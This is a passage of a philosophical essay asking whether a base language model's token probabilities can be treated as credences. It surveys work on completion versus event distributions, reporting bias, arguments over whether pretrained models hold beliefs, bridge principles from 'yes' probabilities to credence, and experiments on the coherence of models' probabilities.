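One can also compare the probability of a sentence with that of the event it describes. Models separate likely events from unlikely ones less well than from impossible ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that this is because text over-represents unlikely events and hardly ever describes impossible ones. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found that models can even give sentences about impossible events a higher probability than sentences about possible ones. They tested base models on pairs such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, and "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". On pairs of this type, where only the impossible ending is related to the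 topic, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Larger models did no better. Practically nobody writes either sentence, so it is hard to say which one a perfect predictor of text should rate as more probable, and some of this may be bad prediction. Either way, it would be a mistake to read those probabilities as credences about the events described.

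### Completions, responses and events

Wagner and Abend generalize the objection in their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that researchers fail to distinguish three distributions. A completion distribution gives the probability of each continuation of a text. A response distribution gives the probability of each answer from someone trying to answer well. An event distribution gives the probability of each outcome in the world.

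Even the first two can differ when they seem to concern the same words. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often writers continue with "are". If the prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next, "are" should get a probability close to 1, provided it is the most common continuation. Wagner and Abend therefore reject a claim they find in earlier research, that a perfect model would give the same probabilities both times.

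Their biased coin, described earlier, can give a different number for each. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Distribution | What it describes | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | How often writers put "heads" at this point | 0.7 |
| Response | What to say in order to be right as often as possible | 1 |
| Event | How often the coin lands heads | 0.6 |

The completion figure is higher than the event figure because, in this example, writers favour the word "heads" however the coin lands. All three numbers are correct, but only the last is a sensible credence that the next toss will land heads.

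Text and event probabilities coincide where writers faithfully report what they have seen. For a writer who has not seen the outcome, Wagner and Abend give two conditions that together are sufficient for the probabilities to coincide. The first is correct belief, which means that the writer's estimate equals the probability of the event. The second is faithful reporting, which here means that the writer chooses an answer at random in proportion to that estimate. Someone who thinks that heads has probability 0.6 would have to write "heads" six times out of ten and "tails" the other four.

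People who want to be right give the answer they think most likely. Suppose a thousand forecasters all correctly judge that rain tomorrow has probability 0.6, and each must answer yes or no. They will all write "yes", so the text probability of "yes" is 1, although nobody has lied, joked or made a mistake. This matters for base models because people tend to answer questions with their best guess.

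Wagner and Abend also consider a whole population of writers. In a 2022 survey of American adults that they cite, 80% said the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat and 10% were not sure. A model that draws its answers in these proportions will tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat, without mentioning that most people disagree. A model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a probability of 10% just because 10% of people believe in it. Raw text is an even worse guide, because researchers can correct a survey for who answers but can't do the same for a collection of web pages.

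The share of people who give an answer can also be lower than the credence the answer deserves. Suppose a hundred people answer a yes/no question independently, and each has an 80% chance of being right. About 80 will agree, and those 80 are almost certainly right. Someone who knew this and had a credence of only 0.8 in the majority's answer would be ignoring most of the evidence. Wagner and Abend note that this reasoning requires errors to be independent, which they often are not. Flat-earthers, for example, tend to get their ideas from each other.

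They propose that models put probabilities into words, for example by writing that the coin will land heads with probability 0.6. This removes the incentive to round up, because the most accurate answer to a request for a probability is the probability itself. They concede that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but they see this as a flaw in the models that better training could fix. The abstract on the conference's website, under the title *Position: Express Your Doubts*, calls this the only theoretically sound method, while the preprint of May 2026 calls it "a theoretically sound method".

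The proposal doesn't solve the problem for a base model. If the prompt is "The probability that people landed on the Moon is", the model predicts what number somebody would write next, and that person might be a sceptic or joking. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that a model must infer something other than the distribution of its training data to state good probabilities, and that in practice developers rely on extensive further training for this. Their method may be a good way to get world credences from a chatbot, but it doesn't support reading them off a base model's average.

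### How much factual text is sincere

A supporter of the view can reply that the objection gives too much weight to trolls and novelists. Most people who write about plain matters of fact mean what they say and are usually right, so the gap between text credence and world credence should usually be small.

For many questions this is correct. The gap is small whenever authors would write the true answer, whatever it turned out to be. They generally would when the answer is settled and easy to look up, nobody has a motive to dispute it, and the question doesn't invite jokes, as with the capital of Peru or the director of *Fight Club*. If 97% of the people who answer the *Fight Club* question write that David Fincher directed it, a base model's probability of 0.97 for that answer is close to what a well-informed person would give.

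Even so, the average isn't quite the same as a credence. Someone with a credence of 0.97 that Fincher directed the film should be willing to pay $3 for a bet that returns $100 if he did not. Anyone who has just seen him credited as director would think the bet a waste of money.

Sincerity also isn't enough, as the thousand forecasters show. The reply works only if authors are also well informed and nearly unanimous. Where sincere people disagree, as they do about diets, the average reflects how opinion divides among those who write about the subject and how much each of them writes. There is some direct evidence that frequency is a poor substitute for reliability. Gordon and Van Durme report an earlier evaluation in which people judged 480 of KNEXT's claims. Claims that the program had found at least twice were judged more acceptable than those it had found once, but finding a claim more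 than twice made little difference to its quality.

The reply fails completely for questions about how common something is, because reporting bias distorts the average on these questions even when every sentence is sincere. It is also weak for conspiracy theories, popular misconceptions, facts that have changed recently and future events. This is a problem for the view because these are most of the questions on which anyone would want to know a model's credence. For an easy question, such as what the capital of Peru is, almost any method of finding the model's credence would give the same answer.

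### Text as part of the world

Another reply is that text is part of the world, so the contrast between them is false. Documents are physical things, and writing "yes" is an event like any other. So a credence that the next word will be "yes" is a credence about the world, and a base model has an enormous number of such credences.

This is true, and it shows that "world credence" is a slightly misleading name, because both credences are about the world and differ in which proposition they concern. But the view under discussion is that 0.779 is a credence that people landed on the Moon, and that proposition can be true while the next word is "no". Similarly, a lawyer may be 90% confident that a jury will acquit her client and also certain that he is guilty. Her confidence in the verdict is about the world too, but nobody would conclude from it that she thinks he is probably innocent.

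The reply also leaves unclear what a text credence is about after training. During training, the next word is a fact about an existing document. When a researcher types a new question about the Moon, there is no document or author, so there is no next word for the model to be right or wrong about until a program draws one. The 0.779 is probably best read as a credence about what an author would write if there were one.

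## The position that a base model has no beliefs

A stronger position is that a base model has no beliefs about the Moon at all, either in its output or inside the network. Hofweber and colleagues take this position in the same paper where they derive credences from token probabilities. The two proposals are compatible because the formula is meant for models that have beliefs, and they argue that a model that has only been pretrained generally has none. The formula would still give a number for a base model, but that number would not measure the strength of any belief.

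### Truth as the standard of correctness

Hofweber and colleagues think one argument that language models have beliefs is too quick. The argument is that language models know that Paris is the capital of France, and nobody can know something without believing it. But a network could carry a great deal of information without believing any of it. A reader can learn from a dictionary that knows nothing, and tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife although the snow has no knowledge of animals.

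They grant, for the sake of argument, that a network's internal states represent the world. They then argue that these representations are still not beliefs:

1. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief. A false belief is defective simply because it is false.
2. The standard for a base model's internal states comes from the model's task, which is to give each token the probability that the training text supports.
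3. An internal state is therefore correct if it helps to produce those probabilities and defective if it hinders them. Its truth matters only as far as truth helps.
4. So none of these states is a belief.

The first step is to distinguish belief from other kinds of representation. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant represents something false without making a mistake, but someone who falsely believes they are the head chef is mistaken, even if the belief makes them more confident in the kitchen.

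The argument applies even to a network that contains an accurate picture of the world. Hofweber and colleagues accept that building such a picture may be the most efficient way to learn the text. But a simpler, inaccurate picture might work better, and then its inaccuracy would not be a fault. For example, a network might predict much of what people write about Sherlock Holmes equally well if it represented him as a real detective. A person who believed he was real would be wrong, but the network's state would not be faulty by the standard in step 3.

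The argument less clearly rules out beliefs about text. If an internal state is correct when "yes" follows the question 77.9% of the time, then its standard of correctness looks very much like truth about what people write. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) comes close to this view, arguing that any implicit beliefs a language model has must be about statistical correlations between tokens. So one could accept the first three steps, conclude only that the model has no beliefs about the Moon, and still allow it a credence of 0.779 that "yes" comes next in the text.

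### Which models could have beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues make three exceptions. The first is for models tuned for truthfulness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train it to give answers that would earn high ratings. If the raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can become beliefs. The second is for models that receive perceptual input, for example from a camera. The third is for models whose developers chose the training text because it was true.

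The third exception matters most here because such a model could have beliefs after pretraining alone. However, its developer must have chosen the training text because it was true. Suppose that two developers train identical networks on the same encyclopedia, one because it is accurate and the other because it is free. The trained networks could have identical parameters, yet only the first would be a candidate for having beliefs. This is odd but not absurd, since functions often depend on history. A doorstop that won't hold a door is defective, but a stone that happened to be holding the door and then rolled away is not. Still, no experiment on the two networks could reveal which of them had beliefs, so knowing that a network had beliefs in this sense would be of little use in predicting what it does.

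Hofweber and colleagues have doubts about the exceptions. Human raters reward what they believe, which may be false, and a camera records only how things look. Hofweber and colleagues leave these problems open, noting that similar ones arise for human minds. The doubt about raters also weakens the contrast with pretraining. When a sincere author answers a factual question, log loss rewards the answer the author believed, much as raters reward the answers they believe, but log loss rewards a liar's answer just as much.

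### Incoherent training data

Hofweber and colleagues argue that the norm of logical coherence doesn't apply to base models, so a base model that contradicts itself isn't irrational in the way a person with contradictory beliefs is. The training text contradicts itself and the model's task is to learn that text, so requiring coherence would interfere with the task. People's evidence can conflict too, but it is evidence about a world that contains no contradictions, so people ought to be coherent.

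This conclusion depends on step 2 of the main argument. If some of a base model's states did have the task of representing the world, contradictory training text would be like conflicting testimony, and the model would have the same reason as a juror to be coherent. Even a model whose only task is to represent text has something coherent to represent, because the facts about which documents contain which words are consistent even when the documents disagree about the Moon.

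Disagreement among authors doesn't make their average incoherent, either. Suppose an author of kind *a* has credence *c*ₐ in a claim and 1 − *c*ₐ in its negation, and that the author weights *w*ₐ are the same for both. The two averages then sum to

Σ *w*ₐ *c*ₐ + Σ *w*ₐ (1 − *c*ₐ) = Σ *w*ₐ = 1,

however much the authors disagree. Incoherence comes from authors who contradict themselves, from people who write what they don't believe, and from weights that change with the wording of the question.

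Base models may still be coherent in practice, even though they have no duty to be. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* measured how pretrained-only models from five families change the probabilities they assign to propositions when the prompt supplies evidence. Larger and more capable models followed Bayes' theorem more closely.

That result also bears on a different reason for denying that models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong counter-evidence. They answer that although a trained network's parameters no longer change, evidence in the prompt changes its internal activity, and this can count as revising a belief for as long as the text lasts. In a base model, though, such a change is hard to interpret, because a prompt that describes photographs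 of the landing sites is evidence both that people landed on the Moon and about what sort of person is writing, and either could raise the probability of "yes".

### Beliefs that belong only to the authors

Andreas argues that because authors disagree, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any proposition. He makes this argument in a footnote objecting to earlier research that attributed beliefs to whole language models and tried to make those beliefs more consistent.

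He uses "belief" to mean roughly a part of the model's state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. A model starting a new text is not committed to any set of beliefs. Each sampled token adds information about who is writing, so a single unlikely word can lead the model to write the rest of the text as an eccentric author would. He concludes that the network as a whole is "clearly not" an agent with something to communicate, because the articles generated in his encyclopedia experiment could contradict each other.

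Andreas's argument is narrower than Hofweber and colleagues' because it depends on authors disagreeing, whereas theirs would apply even if every author agreed about everything. People who disagree about the Moon landings still agree that there is a Moon, so "any proposition" seems too strong. Even where authors disagree, it might be efficient for a network to have a single representation of what happened and a separate one of which kinds of author get it wrong. Andreas gives a good reason not to assume that a model has an overall belief, but he doesn't show that it lacks one.

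His point counts heavily against treating the average as a credence. If only the modelled authors have beliefs, then nobody has a credence of 0.779, because none of the three kinds of author in the earlier table has it.

### Truth as a means to prediction

The best-known reply to this kind of denial is Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). It responds to Shanahan and to Bender and colleagues, whose 2021 paper called language models "stochastic parrots", but not to Hofweber and colleagues. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that these critics wrongly infer that nothing inside a model can be sensitive to truth because the model only outputs token predictions. Telling true claims from false ones may be a good way to predict tokens. An investor who cares only about her returns still has beliefs about which firms will do well, and needs them to make money. Decision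 theory describes all rational agents this way: they value only utility, and have beliefs because beliefs help them get it.

Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that this always happens. They cite evolutionary models in which organisms do better by misperceiving their situation, and others in which organisms do better by not learning from their environment at all. They therefore conclude that whether predicting text favours beliefs is largely an empirical question.

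Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments show how hard it is to tell whether a language model has beliefs. They tried a published method for finding beliefs inside LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. The method trains a probe, without labels for which sentences are true, to give each sentence and its negation probabilities that sum to about 1 and lie close to 0 or 1. The probes met these conditions but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, where 50% is the lowest possible score. Most had only learned to recognise negation. Levinstein and Herrmann add that a probe could also meet the conditions by detecting whether a claim is both true and commonly believed. This is a serious problem for a base model, because one would expect it to represent what people commonly believe.

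The reply shows that training on prediction doesn't prevent a network from tracking the truth. Hofweber and colleagues already accept this, since they allow that a base model may contain an accurate picture of the world. They deny that truth is the standard for that picture, and the example of the investor doesn't help on this point. Her beliefs are defective if they are false, however much money she makes, but we knew that she had beliefs before we asked what she wanted. We are still trying to find out whether a network has any.

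The reply does not favour the averaged distribution either. The investor's beliefs are distinct from the trades they explain. Similarly, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for belief in an internal representation that marks a claim as true or false and helps determine the output. They require this representation to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. The probability of "yes" meets the last criterion poorly because it is the end result of the computation, so no earlier step can use it.

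In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether a single degree of belief, inferred only from a model's outputs, predicts how the model will respond to new prompts. For highly capable models, it predicts responses well enough that they find it useful to describe those models as having beliefs. This is evidence against the claim that no language model has beliefs. But the inferred degree of belief is whatever value best explains many responses, and it need not equal the probability of "yes" after any one question. They also examine how far models comply with decision rules and payoffs in their instructions. Developers mostly strengthen this ability after pretraining, so the approach seems better suited to chatbots than to base models.

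### The comparison with evolution

Herrmann and Levinstein also compare training with evolution. Evolution selects for reproductive success and not separately for true beliefs, but it still produced people, who track the truth in some domains some of the time.

This comparison challenges step 2 more seriously than the investor example does. If the standard for an internal state came entirely from what the selecting process rewarded, human beliefs would be judged by whether they helped people reproduce. If a man had nine children because he falsely believed he was very attractive, nothing would be wrong with his belief. But by step 1 his belief is defective because it is false. So either people have no beliefs, or a state can have truth as its standard even though the process that produced it rewarded something else.

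A defender of the argument could answer that people have capacities, such as perception, whose function is to get things right. Evolution favoured hearts because animals with hearts left more descendants, but the function of a heart is to pump blood, and a heart that doesn't pump is defective however many offspring the animal has. On this account humans can have beliefs, but so might a base model, because part of its network might help with prediction by matching the facts, and matching the facts could then be that part's function.

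The comparison with evolution doesn't show that any network has such a part, since evolution also produced mosses, which don't have one. Evolution and training also exert different pressures. Someone with a false belief about where a cliff ends is likely to suffer for it, but training penalizes a text predictor's mistake only if it makes the text harder to predict. Training therefore rewards a misconception that most writers share.

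Even if the comparison between training and evolution succeeds, it doesn't support treating the averaged distribution as the model's credence. On this comparison, training rewards predicting tokens as evolution rewards leaving descendants, and beliefs develop along the way. Inferring the model's credence from its output would then be like inferring a woman's beliefs from the number of her children.

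### What the parts of a network are for

Whether step 2 is right depends on how a system gets its functions. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adopts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, on which a system's function is to bring about the outcomes that reinforced its behaviour in the past. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit persisted because those things were usually flies. A frog that catches a flying speck of dirt has therefore failed to perform its function, even though it behaved as frogs normally do.

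For a base model, this account gives the same result as Hofweber and colleagues' argument, at least for the whole network. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that kept answering "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would still predict what people write. Pretraining reinforces likely continuations, so the answer would be a success by that standard.

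Williams argues, however, that the task of the whole network doesn't determine the functions of its parts. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, a network might first retrieve the real capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth. The part that retrieves the capital could have the function of matching the world, even though the network's output does not. Or the network might have no such part and rely directly on which city names tend to appear with which countries.

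Williams proposes an experiment to tell these two explanations apart. Researchers would alter a network's internal activity so that it matched either the real capitals or the patterns in text more closely, using countries where the two differ. Australia is probably one, since people are likely to mention it more often with Sydney than with Canberra. To support the explanation based on facts, matching the real capitals would have to improve the network's prediction of text more than matching the patterns did. Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They pushed two models' internal activity away from a city's real coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. But, as Williams points out, they scored the answers by whether they were true instead of how probable they were as text, and they didn't test the rival explanation.

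In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) similarly think pretraining can give a model's internal states the function of tracking things outside language, most plausibly in limited domains such as Othello. But they explicitly don't claim that such a model has a mind or any conception of truth. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise regard representation as only one part of belief, the other being a stable disposition to act. So the doubt about function allows that a base model might have beliefs, but doesn't establish that it does.

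In Williams's example, any beliefs the model has would also be separate from its averaged next-token distribution. The state that might count as a belief is the one that matches the real capital, whereas the output includes adjustments for whoever might be writing.

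## How token probabilities could become credences in propositions

Even if base models can have beliefs, contrary to Hofweber and colleagues' argument, we still have to decide which token probabilities to use as a model's credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A token such as "Yes" expresses a proposition only as the answer to a question, and which proposition it expresses depends on the question. So the view that the averaged next-token distribution is the model's credence needs a bridge principle that specifies which tokens count, and after which prompt.

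Keeling and Street formulate three such principles and reject them all. The second and third each fix a fault in the one before. This table gives invented probabilities for the next token after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?"

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Other affirmations ("yes", "Sure", "Absolutely") | 0.15 |
| "No" | 0.08 |
| Other denials | 0.02 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
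| Everything else | 0.08 |

### From "Yes" to a ratio

The simple bridge principle uses one token:

cr(X) = p("Yes" | q),

where cr(X) is the model's credence in the proposition X and *q* is a prompt that asks whether X is true. With the numbers in the table, the credence is 0.55. Keeling and Street object that "Yes" is only one of many tokens that affirm the claim, and there is no reason to favour it. If people began to write "Sure" instead of "Yes", the model's credence would fall although nobody had changed their mind about the film.

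The additive principle therefore counts every affirmation:

cr(X) = Σ p(t | q), summed over all tokens *t* that mean yes.

This gives 0.70. But models also give some probability to tokens that neither affirm nor deny anything. Keeling and Street's examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke", but a base model has more ordinary reasons to predict something other than an answer. Exam papers usually follow a question with another question, and newspapers follow a headline that asks a question with an article. If half the copies of a question in the training text went unanswered, a good predictor's additive credence could never exceed about 0.5, however obvious the answer.

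The normalised principle divides by the total probability of giving an answer:

cr(X) = A / (A + D),

where *A* is the summed probability of the affirmations and *D* that of the denials. In the example, this is 0.70/0.80 = 0.875.

Hofweber and colleagues reach the same ratio in *Are language models rational?*, which calls this approach the Minimal Assent Connection. A model "minimally assents" to a claim if it gives a high enough probability to "yes" after the question "Is it the case that …?", and the ratio makes assent a matter of degree. They considered forcing the model to choose between "yes" and "no", either through the prompt or by blocking other tokens, but decided against it because this changes the model or the text it has to continue, and the method would no longer apply to every model as it stands.

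Their affirmations and denials include whole phrases, such as "I couldn't agree more". Whole phrases work better than single tokens because the first word of an answer can mislead. For example, "No doubt about it" is an affirmation that begins with "No". But nobody can list all such phrases because, as Keeling and Street point out, there are infinitely many. For practical purposes, Hofweber and colleagues suggest using only "yes" and "no". In the example, that gives 0.55/0.63 = 0.873, almost the same as the full ratio. They say it is an empirical question how good the approximation is for a real model.

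### Hedged answers

Keeling and Street object that the ratio ignores "probably" just as it ignores "triangle". The ratio counts "Yes" and ignores "triangle" because only "Yes" expresses an attitude to the claim. But "probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express attitudes to it, so by the same reasoning they should be counted.

Hedged answers are hard to convert into a credence because they involve two numbers, the probability that the model gives to the word and the degree of confidence that the word expresses. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine them. If "Probably" counts as a full affirmation, the credence in the example is 0.82/0.92 = 0.891. If it counts as 0.7 of an affirmation and 0.3 of a denial, the credence is 0.852. The difference is small here, but it could be larger on a question about the future, where most of the probability might go to hedges. "Probably"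 may also be the first word of "Probably not".

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave hedges out when determining a model's credence. A speaker should say "I am certain" only if her credence is very high, and they want to ask whether a model meets this standard. If its hedges helped determine its credence, comparing them would be partly circular. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that Fincher directed it" as "Fincher directed it, and I am quite sure of that", and counting only the first half as assent.

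This policy is reasonable for a chatbot, whose "I am quite sure" at least looks like a comment on its own state. It suits a base model less well, because when it predicts "probably", it predicts a word that some author might write, and the hedge is about that author's confidence. "Probably" is also harder to separate from the claim than "I am quite sure", since someone who answers "probably" has not asserted the claim.

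Leaving hedges out also changes the author weights. The ratio is the probability of an affirmation given that the author writes a flat yes or no, so the weight of each kind of author becomes proportional to

p(a | q) × p(flat answer | a, q).

Dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" gives too much weight to writers who don't hedge, so it is a poor way to find out what anyone believes. Suppose that 80% of the people who write about whether a certain diet works are careful writers, who answer "probably not" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth time. The other 20% are enthusiasts, who always answer "yes". "Yes" then has probability 0.2 and "no" has probability 0.08, so the ratio gives a credence of 0.2/0.28 = 0.71 that the diet works, although four in five of the writers think it probably doesn't.

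Hofweber and colleagues add that their definition captures only "revealed belief" and would fail for a model that had learned to answer contrary to what it believes. This problem can arise even if a base model hasn't learned to lie, because it predicts liars' answers along with everyone else's, and the ratio doesn't discount those answers.

### Counting sampled answers

A researcher can also ask the same question many times and count the answers instead of reading off probabilities. In Keeling and Street's example, a model that answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials appears about 95% confident in that answer, while one that names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times appears only about 40% confident.

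For one-token answers, the share of trials that produce each answer approaches its token probability as the number of trials grows, so counting answers still requires a bridge principle. The shares also depend on the temperature and on whether the program excludes unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street recommend a temperature of 1 and no cut-off. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the shares reflect the model's credences.

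In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) explicitly state the missing premise as an assumption, that the distribution of a model's sampled answers, grouped by meaning, is the same as its credences. They think most research that counts sampled answers tacitly relies on this assumption. They explain that it is not true by definition, because the randomness in the answers comes from how a program draws tokens, whereas a credence reflects uncertainty about the world. For base models, the assumption is nearly the same as the disputed view.

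### Wording as evidence about the author

Keeling and Street point out that equivalent questions can get different probabilities. This counts against all three of their bridge principles, because a bridge principle also has to specify the prompt. On the mixture account, the probabilities should differ, because the wording is evidence about who is writing. People tend to ask "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" when they have heard the claim and have doubts, or are writing a quiz. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" is more likely to come from someone who simply wants to know.

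Leaving out the question does not avoid the problem. One could give the model an empty context and compare the probabilities that a new document opens with "Fincher directed Fight Club" and with "Fincher did not direct Fight Club". But the beginning of a document is still a context, and some kinds of author are more likely than others to open with a bare statement of fact. The probabilities also depend on how the statements are worded.

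Moreover, all possible openings must share the same total probability. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) describes a language with just four sentences: *p*, not-*p*, *q*, and "*p* or not-*p*". If *p* and *q* each have probability 1/4 and not-*p* has probability 0, then only 1/2 is left for "*p* or not-*p*", which cannot be false and so deserves a credence of 1. Comparing a sentence only with its own negation avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how often people bother to deny the claim. People mostly deny what somebody else has asserted, so they write many sentences correcting a popular myth and none correcting a falsehood that nobody believes.

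Another repair, averaging over many wordings weighted by how often people write each one, gives

Σ p(q) p("yes" | q) / Σ p(q),

where both sums run over the wordings. This is the probability of "yes" given that somebody has written the question in one of those ways. It is a perfectly well-defined number, but its author weights are those of the people who raise the question at all. For whether the Earth is flat, that group probably includes few geologists. The result also depends on whether the list includes "Fincher directed Fight Club, right?", which invites agreement, or a French translation, which brings in French film critics. Keeling and Street mention averaging over wordings in a footnote, and say that it would need its own argument for why a model's credences should show up in the result.

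The third repair is a plain format, such as "Question: Did Fincher direct Fight Club? Answer:". A format would leave the author weights unchanged only if every kind of author were equally likely to use it. If p(q | a) is the same for all *a*, it cancels in Bayes' theorem and p(a | q) = p(a). No real format meets this condition. A labelled question and answer suggests a quiz or a school test, whose authors usually know the answers. The format may therefore be a good way to get accurate answers, but it favours one kind of author, just as imitating a textbook does.

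Even with a perfectly neutral format, the answer would still depend on the weights p(a), which depend on the training text. Developers choose which websites to include, which documents to discard as low quality and how often to repeat the rest. If a developer removed half of the forum posts, the neutral answer about the Moon would change, even though the model would have no new evidence about the Moon.

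### How coherent authors can produce an incoherent average

A weighted average of different authors' coherent credences is also coherent as long as the authors' weights stay the same, but changing the question can change the weights.

Take a claim X on which there are two kinds of author. Experts have credence 0.98 in X and sceptics have credence 0.1. Both kinds are coherent, so their credences that X is false are 0.02 and 0.9, and suppose that each writes "yes" with a probability equal to the relevant credence. The question "Is X true?" appears mostly where experts write, and gives them a weight of 0.9 and sceptics 0.1. The question "Is X false?" is more popular with sceptics, and gives each kind a weight of 0.5. The probabilities of "yes" are then

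"Is X true?": 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.892

"Is X false?": 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.46.

These credences sum to 1.352. With a pair of $100 bets like those described earlier, someone who held them would lose $35.20 whether or not X is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

In general, let *c*ₐ be the credence in X of authors of kind *a*, let *w*ₐ be their weight after "Is X true?" and let *v*ₐ be their weight after "Is X false?" The two answers sum to

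Σ *w*ₐ *c*ₐ + Σ *v*ₐ (1 − *c*ₐ) = 1 + Σ (*w*ₐ − *v*ₐ) *c*ₐ.

With only two kinds of author, the last term is the change in the experts' weight times the gap between the two credences, here 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.352. So the incoherence disappears if the two kinds of author agree, or if both questions attract the same mix of authors. It is worst on controversial subjects where each side words the question differently.

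The two probabilities of "yes" can also sum to less than one. If experts had a weight of 0.5 after "Is X true?" and 0.9 after "Is X false?", the sum would be 0.648. Both probabilities can also exceed one half. If sceptics had a weight of 0.6 after "Is X false?" in the original example, the probability of "yes" would be 0.548 for that question and 0.892 for "Is X true?" Hofweber and colleagues expect this of a base model if its training text is incoherent enough, but the calculation shows that it can happen even if every author is coherent.

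A supporter of the view can reply that incoherent credences are still credences. People have them, and Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave coherence out of their definition of credence. They treat it instead as a standard for rational believers, whose dissent from a claim should match their assent to its negation.

That defends the idea that a base model might have credences, but it does not help to find them. After "Is X true?" the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.892, and after "Is X false?" it gives "no" a probability of 0.54. Both answers affirm X, so a supporter has to say which probability is the model's credence in X. Averaging the two gives 0.716, and doing the same for the negation gives 0.284. These results sum to 1, but the averaging guarantees that. The 0.716 is what one would get if experts had a weight of 0.7 and sceptics 0.3, and neither question produces those weights.

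### Tests on models with only pretraining

The calculation shows what a perfect predictor could do, not whether real models' probabilities are consistent with one another. Most of the recent tests of this have used post-trained models.

In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) studied the effect of mixing authors by simulating groups of them. Each simulated author had a consistent opinion about how to rank some objects and wrote in an artificial language that could only express such rankings. Betz and Richardson then trained small networks from scratch on the texts. The networks learned to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one, but their training was otherwise much like a base model's. Their degrees of belief roughly matched the share of authors who accepted each sentence, and their judgments were inconsistent about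 as often as the authors' combined votes were.

The reason is a well-known problem with voting. Suppose one author ranks three objects A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. Each author is consistent, but no ranking satisfies all three majorities. Betz and Richardson found the same pattern in XLM-RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks. It put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

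The credences can still be coherent, since a credence of 2/3 in each of the three sentences amounts to a credence of 1/3 in each author's ranking. The contradiction arises only if every credence above one half counts as a belief. But Betz and Richardson also found that the trained networks were mostly more confident than the authors' votes warranted, which can make the credences incoherent. At most two of the three sentences can be true together, so coherent credences in them sum to at most 2. Three credences of 2/3 sum to exactly 2, but three credences of 0.8 sum to 2.4.

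Betz and Richardson's follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), uses a similar language with 200 names and two relations, *R* and *S*, which work like "less than" and "greater than". It treats the probability a network gives to "R" filling the gap between the names *a* and *b* as the network's credence that *a* stands in relation *R* to *b*. Most of Keeling and Street's objections to bridge principles don't apply here, because the language has no hedges and hardly any synonyms. Even in these favourable conditions, pretraining on consistent texts left the networks with credences that violated the probability axioms. The credences came closer to obeying the axioms when the networks trained further on texts they had generated themselves.

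In a companion experiment, Hofweber and colleagues pretrained a model on partly synthetic text with a known degree of incoherence. The model's probabilities appeared to track that degree. They take this as a good sign for the rationality of models, because it suggests that coherent text would produce a coherent model. The result also suggests that a model trained on ordinary web text, which is full of contradictions, would be incoherent.

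*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of ordinary base models, covering twelve pretrained models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. One task paired sentences such as "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is not a dog", and checked whether the model accepted exactly one sentence in each pair.

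They rescaled the raw probability of "dog" according to how many continuations were plausible at that point, because the raw probability is low whenever many other words could also come next. In one of their examples, a very small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", and rescaling raised this to 0.58. After "A computer is an", the rescaled probability was 0.001.

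A model passed an item if the rescaled probabilities made it more likely than chance that exactly one sentence held. For rescaled probabilities *u* and *v*, which the test treats as independent, this requires

u(1 − v) + v(1 − u) > 1/2,

and that is true only when one of them is above one half and the other below. A model that tossed a coin for each sentence would pass half the time. The twelve models passed on 16% to 23% of the items, so they usually accepted both sentences or rejected both. On pairs such as "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in France", they passed on 9% to 32%.

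These results count against reading credences off a base model. They are weaker evidence that the models believe contradictions, because the rescaled number measures whether a word is an acceptable continuation. For example, "dog" is acceptable after "A golden retriever is not a" because the sentence could continue "dog for people who like a tidy house".

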